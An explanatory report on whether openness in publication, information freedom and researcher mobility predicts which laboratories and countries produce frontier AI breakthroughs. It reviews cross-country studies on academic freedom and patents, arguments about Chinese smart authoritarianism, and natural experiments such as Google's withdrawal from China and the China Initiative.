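# Does research openness predict where frontier AI breakthroughs come from? The evidence and its use in forecasting

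## What openness, breakthrough and prediction mean

A handful of laboratories, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. Governments, investors and researchers try to forecast which laboratory or country will lead, and many of them judge by openness. An open laboratory publishes its methods or gives its models away. An open country lets people read, argue and travel freely, and admits researchers from abroad. These forecasters expect breakthroughs to come mostly from open places, so they expect censoring states and secretive companies to fall behind. The forecasts with the most at stake concern transformative AI, which would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

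The view that research openness predicts where frontier AI breakthroughs come from is hard to test as it stands. "Open", "breakthrough" and "predict" each have several meanings, and people often support a claim that uses one meaning with evidence that uses another.

### Kinds of openness

AI researchers took the word "openness" from open source software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share a program's source code. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, argue that this meaning fits AI poorly. A trained model consists of code and weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, adjusted during training. Someone who downloads the weights and code without the training data or documentation can run the model but cannot properly study it, and building a rival takes resources that few people have. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026),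 in *Untangling AI Openness*, split an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, weights and human labour, each of which a developer can open to a different degree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already taken a similar view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and imagines an extremely open laboratory with always-on webcams and microphones that let outsiders listen to research conversations.

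These schemes mostly describe what a developer releases, but forecasts also depend on the conditions around the developer, so this section defines five separate terms. *Publication openness* is how far a laboratory or country makes its research methods public, in papers, reports or code. *Open weights* means that a developer releases a trained model's weights for anyone to download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. *Information freedom* is how freely people in a country can read, search, discuss and publish. *Researcher mobility* is how easily researchers move and collaborate across borders and between employers. *Central direction* means that a state or a few powerful leaders, rather than many independent groups, choose the research topics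 and allocate the resources. It need not involve secrecy or censorship, since a democracy could run a centrally directed programme and publish every result.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, shows how much these kinds of openness can differ. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under the MIT License, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models. That licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. DeepSeek also explains how it builds its models, and DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two main systems that Barnett (2025) chose for *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which needed well-documented systems. Yet Freedom House, in its country profile *China*, gives the country 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom, including none of the 40 available for protecting users' rights. China also restricts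 researchers' movement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to obtain approval before travelling abroad. By September the curbs were not a blanket ban but covered some spouses and children, even for short trips, according to a further Bloomberg report relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. Restricting engineers' travel while the company releases its models makes some sense if the engineers have know-how that the papers and weights leave out.

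OpenAI and Anthropic are close to the reverse. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) gives the United States, where they are based, 73 out of 100 on the same scale. Customers can use their flagship models, GPT and Claude, only through an API, which lets them query a model that stays on the company's servers. Barnett's study leaves out any methods these firms have developed and used only inside their own closed systems. A firm can also be more open with one model than with another. OpenAI released the weights of a separate model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Averaging all this into one openness score would put DeepSeek and Anthropic together somewhere in the middle and lose most of what a forecaster wants to know.

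National scores also need care because they describe conditions for ordinary internet users, which may differ from those at a favoured laboratory. Vesteinsson describes a two-tier system of this sort in Iran, where the government cut most people off from the global internet while a privileged few could still connect. China's score of 9 does not show whether engineers at its AI companies have a similar exemption.

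### What counts as a breakthrough

One kind of breakthrough is the invention of a foundational method, a technique that later leading models widely adopt. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that today's language models are built on. Inventing such a method can take few resources. The usual measure is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model in 2025 took roughly $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, or 250,000 to 2.5 million times as much.

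Whoever wants to be first to show a new frontier capability has to pay that larger bill. The organisation that invents a method and the one that first uses it at the frontier can easily be different, and in different countries. A laboratory with modest computing power can invent and publish an important method, which a richer one then uses to build the most capable model in the world.

Holding a lead is different again, because it depends on the lag, the time a follower needs to match a capability that the leader has already shown. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was not first, because OpenAI's o1 had already shown strong reasoning, but according to *LLMs4All* it performed on par with o1 at much lower training cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places R1 and Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, close to the frontier on the day of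 release. However, on one test of finding errors in mathematical papers, *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts the best open-weight model 26 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Openness could plausibly help with one of these outcomes and hurt another. A laboratory that publishes a new method gets credit for inventing it but also shortens its own lead. A forecast of who will first reach transformative AI is about who first demonstrates a capability, so a record of who invented the methods bears on it only indirectly, through whatever advantage the inventor keeps.

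### Correlation, signal and cause

"Openness predicts breakthroughs" may mean that open countries or laboratories have had more breakthroughs than closed ones, which is a correlation. It may mean that openness is a useful signal, so that a forecaster who already knows the obvious facts about a new case (its money, computing power and talent) would forecast better after also learning how open it is. Or it may mean that openness is a cause, so that making an actor more open, with nothing else changed, would lead it to produce more breakthroughs.

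An invented example of 100 countries, half of them rich, shows how the first two differ. Rich countries have a 40% chance of a major breakthrough in a given decade and poor ones have a 10% chance. Openness has no effect on either chance, but most rich countries are open and most poor ones are closed.

| Invented countries | Open, with a breakthrough | Closed, with a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 16 of 40 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
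| Poor | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 17 of 50 (34%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

In the table's bottom row, open countries are twice as likely as closed ones to produce a breakthrough, and a forecaster who knew nothing about wealth could use that correlation. But once the forecaster knows whether a country is rich, its openness adds no information, and a poor country would not become more likely to produce a breakthrough by opening up. Talent could explain the correlation in the same way as wealth. The simple correlation is most misleading for unusual cases, such as a rich, well-staffed and closed actor. In the table, closed rich countries do exactly as well as open rich ones.

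However, adjusting for talent can hide a real effect of openness. Bostrom points out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publishing builds a reputation, and that this gives a laboratory seeking the best people a reason to be open. If openness leads to breakthroughs only by attracting talent, it is a real cause, but it will seem to add nothing once the analyst accounts for talent. A forecaster who can already measure talent would then lose little by ignoring openness, but a government deciding whether to loosen its controls would be making a mistake if it ignored openness too.

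A laboratory's competitive position can also affect how open it is. A laboratory that is behind may release its weights to win users, while the leader has more reason to keep its work secret. Open laboratories would then tend to trail even if openness had not held them back.

The best evidence about causes usually comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some researchers and not others, so an analyst can compare the two groups much as in a trial. For example, a government might suddenly block a database that chemists use and mathematicians do not. If the chemists' output then falls by 12% and the mathematicians' by 2%, the block probably reduced the chemists' output by about 10 percentage points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Because both groups live in the same country, differences in national wealth or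 character can't explain the gap. But natural experiments typically measure how a sudden loss affects ordinary academic output, and applying their results to who builds the best AI model requires a further argument.

### Two hypotheses about openness and secrecy

The case for openness starts from the fact that ideas are not used up when people use them. When researchers publish, more people can recombine their ideas and catch their errors, and fewer laboratories waste effort on problems that someone else has already solved. Bostrom adds that a company might publish out of self-interest. Open research helps it recruit and keeps its staff skilled enough to absorb what others discover, and because copying takes time, the company keeps a brief head start anyway. Lambert, who builds fully open models, thinks the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem because its laboratories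 have become less open.

The case for secrecy goes back to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. If rivals can copy an idea immediately, the firm that paid for it cannot earn the money back and will invest less in the next one. An actor that keeps its discoveries secret can sell what nobody else has, spend the proceeds on larger training runs, and find things that only appear at scale. Concentration also helps, because one actor with a great deal of computing power can attempt a run that ten smaller ones cannot.

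Bostrom thinks a general rule pushing every developer towards openness would have an unclear effect on the speed of progress, because it would weaken the incentive to invest. He thinks one laboratory choosing by itself to be more open would plausibly speed progress up, especially in theoretical work, although he also cites an economic model in which giving research away crowds out commercial research and slows growth. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) conclude that releasing models does more to help people integrate AI into products than to advance what the models can do.

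Even if openness speeds up AI research, it may not help anyone forecast who wins. Most arguments for openness are about the whole field, and rivals can read a published idea on the day it appears. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who in 2018 predicted the rise of Chinese AI because he expected the openness and speed of AI research to carry knowledge beyond a small elite. In Lee's argument, newcomers could benefit from the research community's openness without being open themselves.

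Bostrom explains how openness can improve small groups' odds relative to large ones. As an invented example, suppose a breakthrough needs three separate discoveries, and a group's (small) chance of making each one is proportional to its size. Under perfect secrecy, every group must make all three itself, so a group twice as large has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ times the chance of a breakthrough. If others have already published two of the three, the larger group has only twice the chance. On these assumptions, openness helps small groups, but only while ideas are the bottleneck. Once everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom argues, the remaining differences are mainly in computing power and data, so a forecaster should look at those.

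Barnett's evidence is mixed on whether new ideas can still be developed with little computation. Of 36 methods used in two prominent open-weight models, about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which a university group could obtain. But among the methods that needed substantial computation, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trend holds, small independent groups will drop out of more and more kinds of research, and the case for concentration will get stronger.

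### Why secretive inventors look uninventive

Visibility bias is the distortion that arises because analysts can count only disclosed inventions. If two laboratories each make ten equally good inventions a year, but one publishes nine and the other publishes two, the first will appear four and a half times as inventive. The error can grow over time, because the more open laboratory gets the credit when it rediscovers something the other kept secret.

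Barnett acknowledges that a list built from open models misses methods that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have invented and kept inside their own systems. This omission biases any count of methods towards the conclusion that openness and invention go together, which is what such a count is supposed to test. It distorts the record of capabilities less, because companies sell their best models and customers can see what they do, although a company can delay a release.

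The distortion has probably grown. In 2017 Bostrom wrote that most leading AI developers were highly open, and that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. By October 2026 Lambert was contrasting open models with Claude and GPT, which nobody outside the companies can download. A count of who invented the methods of 2017 therefore deserves much more trust than the same count for 2025.

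## Comparisons between countries: freedom, mobility and scientific output

Forecasts that favour open countries are usually based on a pattern in science generally. Scientists in open countries write more highly cited papers, and inventors there file more patents. The pattern is real, but researchers measure openness in different ways, such as by how many scientists cross borders, by academic freedom or by democracy, and they disagree about whether any of these is the cause.

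### Researcher mobility and citations

Wagner and Jonkers (2017), in *Open countries have strong science*, counted three years of citations to nearly 2.5 million publications from 2013. They split each paper among countries according to where its authors worked, so a paper with two authors in Britain and one in Singapore counted as two-thirds British. They then measured each country's citation impact by comparing its citations with the norm for the same fields.

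Wagner and Jonkers built their openness index from four measures of each country: the share of its papers that have foreign co-authors, and the rates at which researchers arrive, leave and return. Countries that score high on one measure tend to score high on the others, so Wagner and Jonkers merged them with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what the measures have in common. The four received roughly equal weight. The index includes no data on censorship or politics, so it measures researcher mobility, not information freedom.

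The index could be calculated for 33 countries and correlated strongly with citation impact ($r^2 = 0.7$, so differences in openness statistically account for about 70% of the differences in impact). Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands scored high on both, while Russia, Turkey, China and Japan scored low on both. South Korea also scored low on both, "against expectations", since it spends a larger share of its income on research than almost any other country. Only six countries broke the pattern. Hungary and Mexico were open but had low impact, while Italy, Spain, Finland and the United States had high impact without being especially open.

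Government research spending correlated with the number of papers but only weakly with their impact, which probably understates how much money matters. A fuller analysis the following year added Estonia and Slovenia and measured spending as a share of the economy. Measured that way, spending correlated with impact, though less strongly than openness did.

The correlation between openness and impact partly reflects country size. A Belgian chemist who needs a specialist partner will often have to look abroad, while a Californian one can find a partner in Boston without adding anything to America's openness score. Wagner and Jonkers suggest size and distance as reasons for the low American score. Papers with authors in several countries also collect more citations on average, so a country with many of them scores higher on both openness and impact. Good science also attracts visiting researchers,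 so impact may produce mobility. A single year of publications can't show which came first, and Wagner and Jonkers do not claim that it does.

The United States and China host most of the frontier AI laboratories, yet both fall in the less open half of this index.

### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) uses far more data, covering 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. Its measure of freedom comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asked more than 2,000 country experts to rate, for every year back to 1900, how free scholars were to choose their research, exchange ideas and criticise the government, and how far universities ran themselves without political surveillance or interference. V-Dem combines the ratings into an index from 0 to 1. The study measures changes in freedom in standard deviations,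 each about a third of that range.

Some countries rank quite differently on the academic freedom index and the mobility index. In 2021 South Korea scored above 0.75 for academic freedom, although its researchers had few links abroad. Singapore ranks near the top for mobility but censors a good deal. A forecaster who treats the two indices as measures of a single quality, openness, will misread both countries.

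Audretsch and colleagues measured output by each country's patent applications two years later and the citations to its patents five years later. Their regression accounts for differences in average patenting between countries and in worldwide patenting between years. The estimate therefore comes from countries whose academic freedom rose or fell by more than the world's did, as Germany's fell before the Second World War. A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41% more patent applications (a rise of 0.345 in their natural logarithm) and 29% more citations.

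A country that becomes freer in general may get better courts and more foreign investment as well as freer universities, and the courts and investment could raise patenting on their own. Patenting could also affect academic freedom, if governments give universities more or less freedom depending on how inventive the country has been. To address these problems, Audretsch and colleagues use instrumental variables, which must affect academic freedom and have no other connection with patents. One of them is the country's level of liberal democracy five years earlier.

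The calculation first predicts each country's academic freedom in each year from its earlier democracy score. It then relates patents to this predicted freedom instead of the actual figure, which excludes any change in academic freedom unconnected with earlier democracy.

As an invented example, suppose that one more unit of democracy raises academic freedom by 0.5 units and the logarithm of patents by 0.2. If the whole 0.2 came through universities, one more unit of academic freedom would raise the logarithm of patents by $0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4$. But if half of it came through better courts, universities contributed only 0.1, and the true effect is $0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2$. The estimate of 0.4 would then be double the true effect, and we could not detect the mistake from these numbers.

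The method is valid only if democracy affects academic freedom, which the data clearly support, and affects patents only through academic freedom. The second condition is a doubtful assumption because so much else changes when a country democratises, and Audretsch and colleagues admit that it may fail. They also use academic freedom five years earlier as an instrument, which guards against reverse causation if the feedback takes less than five years. It doesn't rule out a slow-moving cause such as competent government, which would also have been present five years earlier.

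Their estimates vary a great deal with the method and the sample:

| How Audretsch and colleagues made the estimate | Change in patent applications for one standard deviation more academic freedom |
|---|---|
| Main regression, no instrument | +41% |
| Democracy five years earlier as instrument | +61% |
| Academic freedom five years earlier as instrument | +39% |
| Main regression, also adjusting for income, population and migration | +32% |
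| Democracy as instrument, with the same adjustments | +25% |
| Only the 25 countries with the most patents | +115% |
| Only countries outside the top 75 | −6% |

The headline 41% comes from the plain regression, without an instrument. Adjusting for income and population lowers it, but these estimates also use about 40% fewer observations, so some of the drop may reflect the different sample. In countries that patent little, more academic freedom brought no gain. The Technical University of Munich, where one of the researchers works, called the link proven in its press release, *More academic freedom leads to more innovation* (2024), and stated that the results held in countries with very few patent applications. For patents, the estimate in the bottom row of the table contradicts the second claim, and the researchers' own doubts about their instrument weaken the first.

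### Whether democracy causes innovation

Studies disagree on whether democracy affects innovation by other routes. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that democratised with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Democracies produce more patents than autocracies, but Gao and colleagues found that becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations or their originality. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, used a different statistical method and data on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, and found that democracy was associated with more innovation.

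Gao and colleagues found no increase in patents after countries democratised. Audretsch and colleagues cite this null result in support of their own study, since an instrument should have no direct effect on the outcome. But if democracy makes universities freer, and freer universities produce many more patents, democratisation should still increase patents. Perhaps democracy also reduces patenting in some other way that cancels the benefit, but then it affects patents by a second route and the instrument is invalid anyway. The different years and control variables in the two studies might explain the conflict. If they don't, the null result counts against the 41%.

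A third study, *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024), followed 121 countries from 2000 to 2010 and counted the patents that the American patent office granted to each. It estimated how much of democracy's effect on patents ran through market institutions (secure property, stable money and light regulation) and how much through the free flow of information, measured by a press freedom index. The market route contributed almost nothing, while the information route added about 6% to patents for a country that moved from clear autocracy to clear democracy. But democracy's total effect in this data was negative, though hard to distinguish from zero, and the information route offset only about 16% of the negative part. Information freedom may help a little, but this is weak support for the idea that free countries out-invent unfree ones because they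 are free.

*Is research performance related to academic freedom?* (Lott and Bornmann, 2026) looks at scientific publications instead of patents. It separates differences between countries, such as Switzerland's average against Russia's, from changes within a country, such as Brazil before and after its academic freedom fell. People often conflate the two. The pooled effect of academic freedom was large between countries, at 1.80, but within countries it was 0.03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Free countries do much better science, but a country that becomes freer does not measurably improve from one year to the next.

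That result does not rule out a slower effect, through schools and reputations that take a generation to build. It also conflicts with a finding described in Social Science Space (2025). Researchers who studied 17 research-productive countries from 1981 to 2007 reported that protecting academic freedom and university autonomy raised both the quantity and the quality of research, independently of government spending. The difference between countries looks well supported, but the effect of changing one country's freedom could be anything from nothing to a few tens of per cent.

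### China and smart authoritarianism

China fits this pattern badly. Its scientific output was negligible until the late 1990s, but by 2020 it had drawn level with the United States in science and technology publications, including highly cited ones, according to *The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge* (Ku and Mu, 2025). Six Chinese universities were among the top 40 academic institutions in the 2016 Nature Index, which counts articles in leading journals, and by 2024 nearly half were Chinese. Generous state funding explains part of this growth, but academic freedom does not, because China's score was already low and fell by a further 0.12 between 2011 and 2021, to below 0.25.

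China's rise does not contradict the 41% estimate. Its freedom score fell by 0.12, a little more than a third of a standard deviation, which implies that it filed about 12% fewer patents than it would have if the score had not fallen. That may be true, but a 12% loss would be hard to see in a country whose science grew from almost nothing to parity with America's in about 25 years. A forecaster who had relied on the direction of the effect would have missed that growth.

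*How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) summarises the argument of the political scientist Jennifer Lind's book *Autocracy 2.0*. Lind starts from what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma. Censorship, repression and corruption keep a ruler in power but stifle innovation, while the free movement of people and information helps innovation but endangers the ruler. Lind argues that China's leaders found a compromise, partly by studying Singapore. They opened up universities and much of the private sector, paid for research, and trained more science and engineering PhDs each year than any other country. They kept political control by less visible means, such as censorship that people stop noticing and surveillance that catches dissent early. She calls this combination smart authoritarianism. As evidence, she cites Chinese firms' dominance in solar panels, batteries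 and drones, and the Global Innovation Index, where China now ranks tenth, ahead of Japan, Germany and France.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, Lind said that a smart authoritarian regime knowingly gives up some growth and innovation to stay in power.

If Lind is right, a national freedom score is the wrong measure to use in a regression. On V-Dem's question about freedom to research, experts choose "severely restricted" when scholars in some disciplines face consistent interference, and "completely restricted" when scholars in all of them do. A country that censors its historians but leaves its engineers alone therefore gets the second-lowest of five answers, although its engineering may be as free as any other country's. The regressions would also average autocracies that open their laboratories with those that don't, and the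 result would describe neither group. And if the regime loosens and tightens in response to the economy, as Lind thinks China did when it cracked down on technology firms in 2020 and eased off from 2023, then freedom is partly a result of economic performance, which is the reverse causation that the instruments were meant to remove.

A weakness of the theory is that almost any event can be made to fit it, since Lind counts both the crackdown and the easing as normal parts of the model. It is also circular to call an autocracy smart because it innovates and then say it innovates because it is smart. A fair test would first classify regimes by how open their markets, universities and information were in a given year, and only then check whether the selectively open ones went on to innovate more than closed autocracies of similar income. Yoon and colleagues list Singapore, the United Arab Emirates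 and Bahrain as countries with little democracy and strong market institutions, so the test need not be limited to success stories. Lind says Saudi Arabia and the Emirates find the model attractive, and their record over the next decade will provide some evidence on the theory.

The study by Yoon and colleagues is the closest thing to a test so far, and its results partly contradict Lind. Lind credits open markets with much of China's success, but Yoon and colleagues found almost no gain from market institutions. On the other hand, they estimate that a lack of information freedom reduces patents by about 6%, a loss that a government could easily decide to accept.

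Bequelin (2026), in *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of Lind's book, doubts that authoritarianism had much to do with China's rise. He points to China's huge home market, its diaspora of entrepreneurs and its luck in being a cheap exporter just as trade was globalising, and to South Korea and Taiwan, which modernised in a similar way with different politics. He describes the innovation Lind has in mind as mostly process innovation, which means making existing things better and cheaper. Lind concedes that China has been weaker at science-based invention. This matters more for AI than the rest of the argument, because a country can excel at process innovation and still build on foundational methods that others invented.

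### What the comparisons are worth for AI

Patents and average citations are poor measures of frontier AI breakthroughs. A new battery casing adds as much to a patent count as a new neural network design. Citation impact is an average over thousands of papers, whereas a single paper introduced the transformer. A country could double its average without ever producing such a paper, or produce one in a year when its average was mediocre.

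The studies of academic freedom are also about universities, while companies build frontier models. Audretsch and colleagues argue that early research is uncertain and benefits from letting people follow their own ideas, while late-stage development benefits from hierarchy and a narrow focus. Inventing a new architecture resembles early research, and a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars resembles late-stage development. Even by their theory, freedom should help a country invent methods more than it helps it to be first with a frontier model.

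Knowledge also spreads between countries, which these regressions mostly don't account for. Ku and Mu measured how China's growth affected universities elsewhere by comparing departments working on the topics where China expanded most with departments working on other topics. One standard deviation more exposure to China's growth was associated with 27% higher growth in highly cited papers in chemistry and 36% in engineering and materials science, but 8% lower growth in clinical and life sciences. The results held when they excluded papers with Chinese co-authors or Chinese funding. Scientists evidently gain from reading what others publish, even without collaborating with them. China must have gained in the same way for decades, but a regression of China's output on its own freedom leaves out the effect of other countries' openness.

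Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, studied nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that just six countries produced 60% of them. They also found that countries tend to become strong in topics close to those they already do well. China specialised in computer vision as early as the 2000s, while America's advantage in language processing appeared only in the last decade of their data. A country's earlier specialities may therefore predict its next strength better than its freedom score does.

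Frontier models come from even fewer countries, chiefly the United States and China. The two score far apart on the academic freedom index, and both are in the lower half of the mobility index. With only two countries to compare, a regression cannot show whether the American lead is due to academic freedom, access to advanced chips, private investment or any other difference between them. An average over 157 countries doesn't help much either, because China is only one of them.

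## Natural experiments: what happened when information or collaboration was cut off

Sudden breaks in access are better evidence about causes than comparisons between countries are. Economists have used three such breaks as natural experiments: the First World War, which split the world's scientists into hostile camps; Google's withdrawal of its search engine from mainland China in 2010; and the US government's investigations of scientists with Chinese ties, which began in 2018.

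### How difference-in-differences works

Most studies of these events use difference-in-differences, the method Gao and colleagues applied to democratisation. It subtracts the change in a group the event didn't affect from the change in a group it did. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared 1,141 economists at mainland Chinese universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google kept working. They chose economists because they need little equipment, so a loss of information should show up clearly in their output. The table gives the averages for these economists, with credit for joint papers split among their authors.

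| Papers per economist per year | 2007–2010 | 2011–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Hong Kong and Taiwan | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Output in Hong Kong and Taiwan did not change, so the estimated effect is the full decline of 0.07 papers a year among mainland economists, or 27% of their previous output.

The comparison group matters more for citations. The mainland economists' citations fell 44%, from 6.44 a year to 3.61, but not all of that drop can be attributed to Google, because citations also fell 25% in Hong Kong and Taiwan, from 3.68 to 2.75. If the mainland had followed the same path, its economists would have had about 4.8 citations a year, and the actual figure is 25% below that.

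The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if Google had stayed. Nobody can check this directly, but the groups did move in parallel before Google left. Something else might still have affected mainland economists at about the same time. Hussinger and Palladini know of no major change in Chinese research policy in those years, though they say smaller changes may have played a part.

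### Google's withdrawal from China

Google had about 40% of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009. Just before Google left China, *Nature* surveyed almost 800 Chinese researchers and found that more than 80% used it to find academic papers. Google's main rival, Baidu, favoured results in Chinese, so the departure made foreign work harder to find, even for people who could still open it.

Hussinger and Palladini estimate the loss at 28% of papers and 30% of citations, after adjusting for each economist's usual output and for changes common to both groups. Mainland economists with foreign co-authors lost less (20% and 22%), presumably because their colleagues abroad told them about new work. The most-cited quarter lost the most, about 39% of papers and 37% of citations, while the least-cited quarter lost 20% of papers and no measurable share of citations. Economists at elite universities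 did no better than the rest, although one might expect the government to have given them better access.

If this pattern held everywhere, censorship would do the most harm to the people most likely to make breakthroughs. But there are several reasons to think 28% is too high, or at least too general. When Hussinger and Palladini weighted the control economists to build a closer-matching comparison group, the estimated loss was 0.037 papers a year, less than half of the 0.08 implied by their main estimate. They describe the result as robust, which is true of its direction but not its size. They also found no effect among economists who had published in the field's leading journals, all of whom had foreign co-authors, although that sample had only about 300 yearly observations.

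The timing is also a little odd, because output dropped in 2011, the first year after the exit, although economics papers often take more than a year to get through review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that researchers needed Google to answer referees' late requests, which is possible but hard to confirm. By 2017 the estimated loss of papers had shrunk to about 14% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People may have found other ways to search.

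*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) studied inventors instead of academics. It matched US patents by inventors in mainland China with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After losing access to Google, the mainland inventors drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, while those in fields close to science were more affected. Because specialist websites and databases stayed open throughout, Zheng and Wang argue that the inventors lost Google's help in finding and absorbing unfamiliar ideas, as well as easy access to documents.

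Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before the exit with Chinese firms that had not. This controls for anything that affected all Chinese firms alike, which a comparison with Taiwan or Japan cannot do. They found a large and lasting fall in the number and quality of patents at firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The fall was greater in regions with their own local web filters, whereas Hussinger and Palladini found that such filters made no difference to economists.

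Hussinger and Palladini date the shock to 2010, while Zheng and Wang date it to 2014. Google stopped censoring its Chinese results in early 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong, but by the end of June mainland users could hardly reach its search engine. Other services, such as Google Maps, lasted longer. On 1 June 2014, China blocked everything that remained.

The two studies date the shock differently, so their estimates measure different things. Zheng and Wang count 2010 to 2014 as years before the shock, though many inventors had already lost Google by then. Their 8% therefore measures the effect of a second loss on top of an earlier one, and probably understates the effect of losing Google altogether. Hussinger and Palladini count the same years as after the shock, and the 2014 block falls in the middle of their later period, so their 28% combines the effects of both events. Their largest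 yearly loss of papers, 41%, was in 2014, although many papers published that year must have been finished before June.

In their online appendix, Kong and colleagues moved the date of the shock to 2012 and still found that affected firms filed roughly 29% fewer patents. That is reassuring if access got worse in steps. But patenting by firms with foreign ties could also have been gradually diverging from that of other Chinese firms for unrelated reasons, and this would show up whichever year they chose.

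### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from November 2018 to early 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage, restricted research collaboration. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, had begun similar investigations in August 2018. Prosecutors brought only 77 cases, but fear spread well beyond the people charged. In a 2021 survey of scientists at leading American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly.

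*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on researchers in China by comparing 23,662 who had worked closely with American co-authors and never with Europeans against 17,858 who had done the reverse. The number of papers by the American-linked group fell by only about 1%, but citations fell by 6% and papers in the top 5% of journals by 9%. These researchers had as many new collaborators as before because they replaced their American co-authors with people from elsewhere, but the replacements had lower H-indexes, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has.

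Aghion and colleagues also estimated the effect of losing one American co-author. If credit is split equally, one American among four authors accounts for a quarter of a paper. The actual fall in top-journal papers was four times larger than this method predicted, about what one would expect if the papers could not have been written without the Americans. The losses were largest among strong researchers. Citations fell by about 13% in the most-cited third and 6% in the middle third, and the least-cited third published no less than before.

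These figures depend on statistical adjustments for field, career stage and earlier success, because without them the two groups often did not move in parallel before 2018. Another team using a similar design found a considerably smaller loss. Aghion and colleagues left out researchers with close ties to both America and Europe, who were more productive on average, and including them might have changed the results.

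The effect on the direction of Chinese research is unclear. In an earlier version, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors* (2023), Aghion and colleagues wrote in the abstract that affected researchers had moved towards more basic research, but suggested in the introduction that some may have moved to more applied topics. They measured a fall in basic research with American co-authors but no overall change in the flow of basic research papers, which fits a change of co-authors better than a change of subject.

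Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, reached a different conclusion about China. They dated the shock to 2016, when American politicians' rhetoric about China hardened, and compared China-based scientists who had mostly cited American work with those who had mostly cited British work. The first group began to cite American research less, especially the newest and most influential papers, but their output hardly fell. Both results can be right. Losing a skilled partner probably does more damage than losing interest in a country's papers, and Aghion and colleagues studied people who depended on working with Americans, whereas Flynn and colleagues studied people who depended on reading American science. The periods also differ, since Aghion and colleagues followed scientists to 2021 and the data in Flynn and colleagues stop in 2019.

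The restrictions also harmed research in the United States. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers based there became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with 78,000 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with co-authors in China published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, and citations to their PubMed papers fell by 10.1%. The fall had already begun in 2019, before the pandemic could have caused it.

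Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had collaborated only with scientists in other countries. Those with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5% less federal funding a year and were more likely to change research topics. Changing topics offset some of the lost funding, but not in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others, and the departures were concentrated in fields that included engineering and computing.

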